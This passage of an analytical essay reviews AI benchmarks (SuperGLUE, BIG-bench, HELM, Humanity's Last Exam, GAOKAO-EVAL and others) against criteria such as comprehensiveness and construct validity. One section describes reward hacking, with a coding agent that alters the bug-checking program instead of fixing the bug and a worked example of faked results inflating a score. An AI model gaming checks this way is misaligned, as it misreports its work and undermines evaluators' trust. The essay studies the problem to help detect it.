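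The second principle is weaker than it sounds. A law school admission test matters a great deal to candidates because it affects their careers, but nobody needs the answers to its questions. The team also removed every question that required a human marker. This made scoring cheap and consistent, but the suite therefore doesn't test whether a system can write a paragraph, even though its exams are for future lawyers and civil servants.

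AGIEval has human results for every task, which few suites do. The average candidate gets 67 percent and the top candidates 91 percent, while GPT-4 got 58 percent in 2023 when it reasoned step by step. These comparisons are rough, however. AGIEval gives the same human scores, 56 for the average and 91 for the top, for all three sections of the law school test. GPT-4 scored 34 on analytical reasoning and 81 on logical reasoning, but human candidates may also have found one section harder than the other.

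Another check raises doubts about the reading questions. GPT-4 answered 51 percent of the American college test's English questions correctly without seeing the passages, about twice the rate expected from guessing. Either some answers are easy to guess from the question alone or the model had memorized them. The published average counts this version without passages as a separate exam, and leaving it out would raise GPT-4's average from 58 to 60.

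AGIEval's questions have been public since 2023, and many were online long before that, so a high score today would be hard to interpret.

### SuperGLUE's rules for choosing tasks

SuperGLUE is unusual because its creators published the requirements that each task had to meet. They needed a replacement for GLUE, which had lasted little more than a year. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) reports that by July 2019 the best system scored 88.4 on GLUE, while people without special training scored 87.1. But systems were still far behind people on some of what GLUE was supposed to measure. On an extra set of sentences that experts had written to probe particular features of English, systems scored 0.42 and people 0.80, where 1 is perfect.

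| SuperGLUE's requirement for a task | Closest of the five criteria |
|---|---|
| It tests understanding of English texts and reasoning about them | None; this sets the subject |
| It is beyond current systems, but most college-educated English speakers can do it | Discriminability, between systems and people |
| Software can score it in a way that agrees with human judgement | Practicality, as feasibility |
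| Public training data already exist, preferably with private test answers | Accessibility |
| Its inputs and outputs are fairly simple | Practicality, as feasibility |
| Its licence allows researchers to use and share the data | Accessibility |

The third requirement excluded some writing tasks because Wang and colleagues considered measures such as BLEU unreliable. Three years later, the Gaokao Benchmark used BLEU to score essays.

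None of the six requirements covers whether a task is useful. They also apply to each task separately, whereas comprehensiveness is a property of the whole set, so eight good reading tasks can meet every requirement and still leave out most of what people do with language. Wang and colleagues issued a public call for tasks and received about 30 proposals. These seem to be the 30 suggestions that Raji and colleagues describe, so their account probably concerns SuperGLUE rather than GLUE. Wang and colleagues removed unsuitable proposals, tested people and BERT, a leading language model of the time, on the rest, and dropped tasks that were too hard for people or too easy for BERT. This is a good way to find a gap between people and machines, but it doesn't produce a representative sample of language use.

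In a review published with the paper, a reviewer for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2019) called SuperGLUE "the most difficult and comprehensive benchmark" they had seen for language models.

SuperGLUE lasted slightly longer than GLUE. In January 2021, about 20 months after the benchmark's release, Microsoft reported that its DeBERTa model had scored 89.9, just above the human average of 89.8. This was effectively a tie, because the overall score has a standard error of about half a point for a system that scores about 90 percent on every task. SuperGLUE gives its eight tasks equal weight, although the largest has 10,000 test items and the smallest 146. The four smallest tasks therefore contribute roughly nine-tenths of the sampling variance, though they contain only 7 percent of the items. Giving the larger tasks more weight would make the overall score more precise, but that score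 would then mostly measure how well systems fill in missing names in news articles.

Klu, a company that sells tools for building AI products, says the SuperGLUE leaderboard is still online but that leading developers effectively stopped submitting after 2022. Passing SuperGLUE no longer shows much, though a system that fails it today clearly lacks basic reading skills.

### BIG-bench and HELM

BIG-bench and HELM, both from 2022, tried to cover far more than eight tasks. BIG-bench invited researchers everywhere to contribute and collected more than 200 tasks, on subjects from linguistics and child development to software debugging. Contributors aimed for tasks that the language models of the day couldn't do.

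This made BIG-bench varied and very easy to extend, but it didn't ensure coverage. Volunteers contribute what interests them, so without an overall plan, two hundred tasks can include ten kinds of word puzzle and nothing about comforting a friend. The collection also didn't stay hard for long. Within months, researchers had picked out BIG-bench Hard, 23 tasks on which models had not beaten the average human rater. OpenAI's Codex then beat the average rater on 17 of them when it reasoned step by step. In 2025, Google DeepMind released harder replacements for all 23.

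BIG-bench is fully public, so its creators put a unique string in its files to help developers keep the files out of training data. Reuel and colleagues found that few benchmarks take this precaution, and pointed out that nobody can force developers to respect it. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it said parts of BIG-bench had accidentally ended up in the training data, and it left the benchmark out of its results.

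HELM, from Stanford University, began with a grid that paired scenarios, such as answering questions or summarising news, with measures. Besides accuracy, the measures included calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right), robustness to small changes in wording, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. A grid like this makes gaps visible, since a cell is left empty if, for example, no dataset tests a scenario in a certain dialect, but it doesn't guarantee good coverage.

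HELM's most useful achievement was probably running many models under the same conditions. Before that, people had often compared models using results that different developers had obtained in different ways. HELM's designers reported that models had previously been tested on an average of only 18 percent of its core scenarios, and that some well-known models had no scenario in common. HELM raised the average to 96 percent.

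HELM's grid is a better idea than most of what has replaced it, but running so many scenarios is expensive, which makes the suite less feasible. HELM also compares models with each other rather than with people. *AGIEval* adds that most of HELM's material came from datasets that researchers had made for language software, not from real situations that test people. The original comparison covered models only up to InstructGPT, the predecessor of ChatGPT, so its rankings are now of historical interest.

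### A test made of questions that models failed

Humanity's Last Exam, from January 2025, accepted only questions that the leading models failed, to keep the test hard. Its organisers offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Of more than 70,000 logged attempts, about 13,000 produced a question that the models failed. Experts then reviewed these questions in two rounds, and the organisers published 2,500. They also kept a private set to check whether developers had trained on the public one.

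*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) was hard for models at first, with reported scores from 2.7 percent for GPT-4o to 13.4 percent for o3-mini, which answered only the questions without images. The scores were low partly because the exam was built from questions that models had failed. A model with a 30 percent chance of answering a question correctly will usually fail it, so the question will enter the exam, and the same model may then get it right on the next attempt. The organisers knew this and warned that small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress.

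Every model's accuracy was too low for a useful ranking, but the models' confidence was more revealing. When the organisers asked each model how sure it was of its answers, GPT-4o's stated confidence typically differed from its accuracy by 89 percentage points, because it was nearly certain of its answers and almost all of them were wrong.

Humanity's Last Exam covers more than a hundred subjects, but every question has a short, definite answer, and only about 14 percent involve an image. One question asks how many pairs of tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. Few people need to know this, and few could tell whether an answer is right. The exam is public and easy to mark, but outsiders can understand almost none of it. The paper introducing it says a high score would show expert-level performance on closed academic questions, but would not by itself indicate "artificial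 general intelligence" or the ability to do research independently.

They also thought models might pass 50 percent by the end of 2025. The exam has lasted longer than many of its predecessors, and it ranked first in the Benchmark Health Index on data up to April 2026. But in October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the exam in its index with HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions divided equally between reasoning and knowledge, and it now lists the original among its "legacy" tests. For a model that scores 50 percent, cutting the test from 2,500 questions to 1,000 raises the standard error from 1.0 to 1.6 percentage points. That loss of precision may be acceptable if most of the discarded questions were faulty or too hard for every model, since neither kind helps to rank models.

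Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, by contrast, uses simple prompts, which Kelly and colleagues grouped into sets of four similar tasks. The top five models got 96 to 98 percent right on single attempts, but on average they solved all four tasks in only 85.8 percent of the sets. Much of this drop would occur even if mistakes fell at random, since a model that is right 97 percent of the time would then get all four right 89 percent of the time. Of the wrong answers, 73 percent involved visual perception, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. An exam made up mostly of text can easily miss this weakness, however difficult its questions are.

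### Two audits

In 2024, Reuel and colleagues rated 24 benchmarks against their checklist of 46 quality criteria. A benchmark scored 15 points for each criterion it fully met, 10 for each it partly met, 5 for each it mentioned and 0 for each it ignored. They considered an average of 10 reasonably good.

| Stage | What it covers | Average score out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Defining the ability, involving experts, giving human and random scores | 10.8 |
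| Implementation | Providing working code, data and protection against contamination | 6.2 |
| Documentation | Explaining how the test works, its limits and its statistical uncertainty | 10.1 |
| Maintenance | Checking the code and responding to users | 9.6 |

Most benchmarks failed to meet basic criteria. Seventeen of the 24 had no easy way to reproduce their original results, and another four had only a partial one. Fourteen neither tested the same model several times nor reported the uncertainty of its score, so readers couldn't tell whether a small difference between models' scores was real. The widely used MMLU came last, with a weighted average of 5.5, while GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, got 11.0. Developers often reported results on both without mentioning the difference in quality.

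The audit mainly covers accessibility and, through its attention to uncertainty, discriminability. It doesn't score whether a benchmark is broad enough or keeps its results comparable after an update. Reuel and colleagues discuss both issues but don't score them, because the right choice depends on the benchmark's purpose or is hard for outsiders to check. Every item counts equally, so comments in the code are worth as much as a definition of the ability being tested. A benchmark could therefore score well and still be a poor guide to progress toward human-level AI. But a low score is hard to excuse, since many of the missing features would take little work to add.

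In *A Framework for Categorising AI Evaluation Instruments*, Cohn, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2022) tried to judge coverage. They described 23 benchmarks, competitions and datasets by 18 features, or "facets", grouped by whether they concern measuring the right thing, measuring it consistently, or treating all systems fairly. Four students and researchers rated the first 13 tests independently, and two of them rated each of the other ten.

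Raters judged a test's coverage biased rather than representative in about a quarter of their ratings. Most tests presented as measures of a general ability also depended on other skills, and GLUE and SuperGLUE were among the clearest cases. For example, a system may fail a reasoning question because it misread the English. Nearly all the tests used fixed sets of items, and almost none adapted their difficulty to the system. Only one tested people and machines working together.

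Raters nearly always agreed on whether scoring was automatic and whether a test was originally for humans. They often disagreed on whether it covered its subject fairly, measured only what it was supposed to measure, or measured an ability rather than success at one task. More documentation would help, because many tests didn't explain clearly what they were for. But the easiest features to check are also the least important for judging progress toward human-level AI, and auditors who want consistent ratings will tend to favour them.

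### The suites compared

These judgements treat each suite as a measure of progress toward human-level AI, which is more than some of them were built to be.

| Suite | Comprehensiveness | Practicality | Discriminability | Accessibility | Extendibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaokao Benchmark (2022) | Weak: English only | Usefulness: partial, since people do need to read and write English. Feasibility: strong, except for essays | Weak: Qin was near the top at launch | Strong: free data, scoring programs and a familiar exam | Strong in design: new papers every year. Little sign of use |
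| GAOKAO-Bench (2023) | Partial: nine school subjects, including written answers | Usefulness: partial, since some answers require explanation. Feasibility: partial, since teachers mark written work | Strong in 2023, probably weak now | Strong: public questions and a familiar exam | Strong: difficulty stayed fairly stable for ten years |
| AGIEval (2023) | Partial: 20 tasks in two languages, but no extended writing | Usefulness: weak, since few people need the answers. Feasibility: strong, since software marks everything | Strong in 2023; doubtful now that models may know the questions | Strong: public questions, code and human scores | Partial: new exams appear, but much of the suite reuses old datasets |
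| SuperGLUE (2019) | Weak: eight reading and reasoning tasks in English | Usefulness: weak, since nobody chose the tasks for it. Feasibility: strong, with automatic scoring | Strong until about 2021, weak now | Strong: free data and tools, with private test answers | Weak: a fixed set of tasks |
| BIG-bench (2022) | Partial: over 200 tasks, but no plan for the whole | Usefulness: weak, with many artificial puzzles. Feasibility: partial, because of its size | Strong at first; models soon passed average people even on many of the hard tasks | Strong: fully public, though this led to leaks | Strong: open to new tasks, though each addition changes the total |
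| HELM (2022) | Partial: a clear plan, but mostly existing language datasets | Usefulness: partial, since scenarios resemble real uses. Feasibility: weak, at up to $10,000 or more per model | Partial: average ranks can change when a model joins | Partial: open methods, but expensive to repeat | Strong: the grid has room for new scenarios and measures |
| Humanity's Last Exam (2025) | Partial: over a hundred academic subjects, but only short, definite answers | Usefulness: weak, since most questions are obscure. Feasibility: strong, with automatic marking | Strong for most models, weaker for the very best, very weak for ordinary people | Partial: public questions that few readers understand | Partial: experts can write more, but filtering against newer models changes the difficulty |

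## Can a benchmark meet all five criteria and still mislead?

A benchmark can meet all five criteria and still measure the wrong thing, because none of them covers construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. Suppose a "reasoning" test covers fifty subjects, costs little to run, separates systems clearly, is open to everyone and gets new questions every year. If systems can answer most of the questions from memory, the test mostly measures memory rather than reasoning.

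### What exams leave out

Examiners write questions that some students will get wrong, so they rarely ask about things every student knows. *How to Write Science Questions that are Easy for People* (Davis, 2015) argued that this makes exams a poor test for machines, which may lack that knowledge. An exam will ask what the movement of soil by wind or water is called, which a program in 2015 could find with a web search, but not whether you can fold a watermelon or whether tearing a page out of one book makes the same page fall out of another copy. Davis therefore proposed tests made up of questions that any ten-year-old should find easy.

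Davis also thought the public could easily misread exam results. In 2013, researchers announced that a program called ConceptNet had the verbal IQ of a four-year-old, and newspapers reported that AI was now as smart as a young child. The familiar scale made the result accessible but also misleading, because ConceptNet couldn't chat, follow directions or make up a story.

Clark and Etzioni replied that exams often test common sense indirectly. In one question, a student puts one plant near a sunny window and an identical one in a dark room, and candidates must say what the experiment tests. To answer "light", they need to know that sunlight comes through windows and that dark rooms have none. Clark and Etzioni added that researchers who write their own common-sense questions will tend to test their own idea of common sense. Davis had accepted that risk but expected it to distort results less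 than human exams would.

The reply shows that an exam score is some evidence of common sense, but not that exams cover common sense well. Davis had already conceded that exams test it now and then. A system with large gaps in its common sense might lose only a few marks, and its total score wouldn't show why it lost them.

Today's language models would probably answer most of Davis's questions easily, but they still make mistakes on questions no examiner would ask teenagers, such as the simple picture questions in Humanity's First Exam.

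### A new exam with an odd pattern of marks

*GAOKAO-EVAL* (Lei, Liang and colleagues, 2024) tested models on the June 2024 Gaokao and limited the main comparison to models released before the exam, so that none could have trained on the questions. The test covered many subjects and included questions with images. Fifty-four experienced examiners marked the written answers without knowing that an AI had produced them, and at least three reviewed each question. The code, answers and results are public, and a new exam comes out every year. It meets the five criteria better than most benchmarks do.

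People are less likely to answer a question correctly as it gets harder. Lei and colleagues described this with a curve from the Rasch model, the item response formula with the same discrimination for every question. In this model, a student with a 50 percent chance of answering one question correctly has a 12 percent chance on a question two units harder.

The models' marks didn't follow this curve. They barely fell as questions got harder, and they varied widely among questions of similar difficulty. The curve's R² was about −0.2, so it predicted the marks less accurately than simply using their average would have. A model with a score of 90 percent might therefore fail questions that a student with 60 percent can answer. One model also reached the right result through faulty steps, and another quoted an ancient poem that never existed.

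This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because Lei and colleagues compared the models with a theoretical curve rather than with students' actual marks, which would also scatter around the curve. They also estimated each question's difficulty from expert judgement and language models' ratings, but the share of students who solved it would have been a better measure.

They also report that examiners disagreed too much about the models' answers, with an "inconsistent score rate" above 32 percent. But this rate counts marks more than one standard deviation from the average, and about 32 percent of any bell-shaped set of marks lies that far out. Without the same rate for students' answers, it is very weak evidence that examiners disagreed too much about the models'.

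The newest model Lei and colleagues tried was OpenAI's o1, also from 2024. R² rose to 0.10 when they used the length of o1's reasoning as the measure of difficulty. That is still a poor fit, and because this measure replaces the human scale of difficulty with the model's own, the result doesn't show that o1 struggles with the questions people find hard.

The study doesn't show whether 2026 models would have the same flat pattern, and the pattern wouldn't be visible on a school exam if they got near-perfect marks. But other recent results, such as those from the Remote Labor Index, suggest that the tasks that are hard for people still differ from those that are hard for models.

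### When people take the test

Many benchmarks are presented as measures of human abilities without anyone checking how people answer the questions. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) gave people 30 items from each of nine such benchmarks. Seven of the benchmarks came from BIG-bench and covered subjects such as irony, dark humour and moral judgement. The other two tested theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe and want. The 117 participants, recruited online, gave about ten responses per item. They rated every answer option from 0 to 100 and then said how confident they were.

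On average, people agreed with the official answer only 69.7 percent of the time. Agreement was 88 percent on simple ethical questions, 73 percent on irony and 45 percent on whether a remark was supportive, where guessing would give 50. The remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" is labeled unsupportive, but participants gave it an average of 69 out of 100 for supportiveness.

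A system with a perfect score on the supportiveness test would disagree with people more than half the time. It would also score far above the human baseline, so a developer could call it superhuman at recognising support even though it had only learned to reproduce a questionable answer key.

Ying and colleagues deliberately chose subjective subjects, and 70 percent agreement is unsurprising for questions about jokes, though it would be alarming for arithmetic. People also make mistakes when a question does have a right answer, so the low agreement doesn't mean that 30 percent of the answers are wrong.

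Ying and colleagues make five recommendations, the first three of which concern human answers. The first is to use the answers of a large enough sample of real people as the standard. The second is to keep the full spread of those answers, because a majority vote turns a 55–45 split into a single "correct" answer. The third is to let each person give a graded answer and state their confidence. Ying and colleagues give the example of the famous photograph of a dress that people see in different colours. Each person is quite certain, but an average of the answers would suggest that everyone is unsure.

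The fourth recommendation is to start from a theory of the ability. Many AI tests of theory of mind rely on the Sally-Anne test, in which a child predicts where Sally will look for an object that somebody moved while she was away. Psychologists designed it to detect a milestone in young children's development, and it is one of many measures of theory of mind. A 2020 review found 220 such tasks and measures. Language models' training data probably also includes descriptions of the Sally-Anne test. The last recommendation is to use richer tasks that resemble real situations, including ambiguous ones.

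These recommendations are for testing whether AI is human-like, meaning that it has doubts and makes mistakes similar to people's. Ying and colleagues distinguish this from human-level, which means doing as well as people. A calculator is above human level at multiplication without being human-like. The first and fourth recommendations matter for almost any test, but for measuring human-level ability, the second and third matter mainly where no answer is objectively right. If the answer key is bad, people who give sensible answers will lose marks and the system's percentile will be too high, even with the large, representative sample that Google DeepMind proposes.

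### Can developers buy skill?

François Chollet, who created ARC-AGI, argued in 2019 that even an accurate measure of skill can give a false picture of intelligence. A person who plays chess well must have learned it, using abilities that would help with many other things. A chess program doesn't need those abilities. Chollet argues that its developers can instead give it skill by building in their own knowledge of the game or supplying enormous amounts of training data.

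In the extreme case, a program could store millions of video game positions with a good move for each. In a new position, it would copy the move from the most similar stored one. With enough data it would play very well but be useless at anything else. Chollet gives the real example of OpenAI Five, which trained on 45,000 years' worth of the video game Dota 2 and beat top human players. Once the public could play against it, people who weren't champions took only days to find reliable ways to win.

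Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it gets. If one student reaches 80 percent on a new subject after ten lessons and another after a thousand, their scores are equal, but the first is much better at learning. A test of intelligence should use tasks that neither the system nor its developers have seen, and control for prior knowledge and practice.

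Most users have good reason not to care how software acquired its skill. A hospital that needs software to read X-rays wants accurate readings. Chollet accepts that skill is the right thing to measure when people only want a system to do a fixed task. But a claim of human-level ability also covers tasks that nobody has listed in advance. An office worker whose company changes its accounting system has to learn the new one, and a test of skill with the old system doesn't show how long that will take.

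*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's definition, accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all there is to intelligence. This seems right, because we also value what people already know. A patient, for example, would choose an experienced doctor over a brilliant beginner.

Systems can also rank differently on learning efficiency and final skill. In *Agent Plasticity* (2026), AI agents practised chess, Go and a simpler board game called Hex. Claude Fable 5 reached the highest level, but GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest estimated learning efficiency, at 298 percentage points of improvement per $1,000 compared with 57 for Fable 5. These figures depend partly on what companies charge for their models, so they don't measure efficiency in quite Chollet's sense. Buyers might still choose different models depending on whether they need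 a strong player now or an agent that adapts cheaply.

Whether AGI has arrived also depends on whether it is defined by skill or by learning. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* examined the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, it found that the claim held under a definition based on performance but not under one based on acquiring skills. One person did all the scoring, and AI has improved a lot since then. But more high scores on familiar tasks won't persuade someone who wants evidence of learning.

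Fully controlling for experience is probably impossible with today's language models. Outsiders rarely know what was in the training data, and people bring decades of experience to any test. Demis Hassabis's idea of training a system only on knowledge from before 1911 would control its experience, but that would require training a new model. A more practical approach is to teach a system something new during the test and measure how quickly it improves.

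### Does a reasoning test measure reasoning?

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) used 29 expert readers to review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Of the papers, 78 percent defined what they were trying to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53 percent presented evidence that the benchmark was valid. Twelve percent took all their items from datasets that were easy to get, and another 27 percent took some of them that way. These figures are approximate because reviewers who read the same papers agreed only moderately. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without publishing at a conference.

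A test built from convenient items can measure a narrower skill than the one it is named for. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics contest that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a high score doesn't show that a model can handle harder numbers.

A benchmark can also measure skills other than the one it is meant to test. GSM8K's school word problems require reading and arithmetic as well as reasoning, so a model that reasons well but multiplies badly will lose marks. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K generally valid as a test of school mathematics but warn against treating it as a test of logical reasoning in general. They recommend testing the other skills separately.

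That is one of their eight recommendations to benchmark builders: define the ability, isolate it, choose representative items, explain any reuse of old data, prepare for contamination, use statistics to compare models, analyse the errors, and justify the claim that the test is valid.

Another way to check validity is to compare tests with each other. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out that if several benchmarks all measure mathematical reasoning, their scores should agree to some degree, which is called convergent validity. Their scores should also agree less with scores on tests of other abilities, which is called discriminant validity.

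*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) applied both ideas to 53 models and 56 benchmarks, eight of which were later set aside because of saturation or formatting problems. Tests of "reasoning" and tests of "knowledge" often ranked the models as similarly as two tests of the same ability did. The scoring method was a better predictor of which tests would produce similar rankings than the ability they were supposed to measure. The results held for models released before and after October 2024.

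The BBQ benchmark is meant to detect social bias. In a typical item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must answer who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might choose John because it is biased or because it reasons carelessly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ agreed more with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. A developer could therefore report a better bias score after improving only the model's reasoning.

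The finding about reasoning and knowledge has another possible explanation. Desai and colleagues' models ranged from very small to very large, and the large ones were probably better at nearly everything. Reasoning and knowledge could therefore be separate abilities and still rank the models in much the same order, just as children aged 3 to 15 with bigger feet know more words because they are older. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't remove the effect of general ability. The result about scoring is harder to explain this way, because general ability should make all the tests agree, not especially those scored the same way.

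### Higher scores without more ability

A popular benchmark can become less valid even if nobody leaks an answer. Bean and colleagues explain that developers keep the techniques that raise their scores and drop those that don't, so their methods gradually fit that test. Keeping the items secret doesn't prevent this if developers can submit repeatedly and see each score.

Training for one exam can raise scores on others. Lei and colleagues trained a model called WQX on Gaokao-style questions, and it improved on four other tests of knowledge and mathematics. They took this as a sign that the Gaokao covers a broad range of skills. That may be true, but WQX may also have become better at taking exams.

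Sometimes a system gets credit for a task without doing it, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a coding agent that has to fix a bug might instead change the program that checks for it. Suppose system A solves 60 percent of the tasks on a benchmark and fakes none. System B solves 55 percent and fakes a fifth of the rest, which adds 9 points. B then scores 64 to A's 60, although A solves more of the tasks.

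None of the five criteria rules out cheating, which can even make a benchmark look better at separating systems. If half the systems fake their results and the others don't, the two groups' scores will be far apart. Error analysis, which Bean and colleagues recommend, usually looks at failed items, but successful cheating is scored as correct. Evaluators should therefore also inspect a random sample of the items that systems got right.

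### The evidence behind forecasts

Forecasters use benchmark scores to estimate when AI will reach human level, so problems with the scores affect the dates they predict. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) audited public evidence up to 12 August 2026 for 62 AI systems and 12 benchmark versions. One common forecasting method relates a system's ability to the amount of calculation used to train it, known as training compute. But only 7 of the 62 systems had both a compute estimate and a time horizon from METR. No closed 2026 system in the sample had a compute estimate, and METR had measured none of the 35 models that anyone can download.

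METR also supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results (73 percent). These measurements are useful, but they aren't 52 independent checks because they all come from one organisation's tasks. If those tasks favour the kind of work that AI does well, most of the evidence will be wrong in the same direction.

Costa also compared seven systems that METR had measured on both its original and enlarged task sets. Each doubling of the horizon on the old set corresponded to about a 2.3-fold increase on the new one. That alone would shorten a doubling time of 165 days to about 137, close to the 131 days that METR reported after the change. Much of the apparent speedup therefore probably came from the new tasks. But seven systems is a small sample, and the 95 percent confidence interval almost includes no change. Costa calculates that detecting a 10 percent change in scale would take roughly 23 to 31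 systems measured on both versions.

Costa chose the 62 systems for the audit, so its percentages don't describe all the evidence about AI progress. They do show that a precise-looking date can be based on little independent data. Costa recommends combining several kinds of measurement, including reliability, cost and experiments in real workplaces, without averaging them into one score.

### What should join the five criteria?

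Several of the requirements raised by these cases follow from the five criteria, at least when we read the criteria broadly.

| Requirement | Do the five criteria already imply it? |
|---|---|
| Include what people find obvious | Yes, through comprehensiveness |
| Measure how quickly a system learns | Yes, if comprehensiveness means coverage of abilities |
| Use tasks that resemble real situations | Mostly, through usefulness |
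| Report statistical uncertainty | Yes, through discriminability |
| Test the same systems on old and new versions | Yes, through extendibility |
| Have independent groups repeat the measurements | Partly: accessibility makes this possible, but somebody has to do it |
| Show that scores reflect the ability in the test's name | No |
| Compare systems with suitable people, using a sound answer key | No |
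| Prevent systems and developers from gaming the test | No |

The list should also include construct validity, a sound human comparison and resistance to gaming. Construct validity matters most, because without it a benchmark can meet the other criteria and still measure the wrong thing. Any claim about human-level AI needs a sound human comparison, although a benchmark that only ranks systems can do without one. Adding resistance to gaming would restore a requirement from Clark and Etzioni's list.

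The human comparison and resistance to gaming require different work, though one could treat both as parts of construct validity. Checking the answer key requires people to take the test, and someone has to inspect what an agent did to catch it cheating. Builders also need to repeat the validity checks after they release a benchmark, because a question that required reasoning from one generation of models may require only memory from the next.
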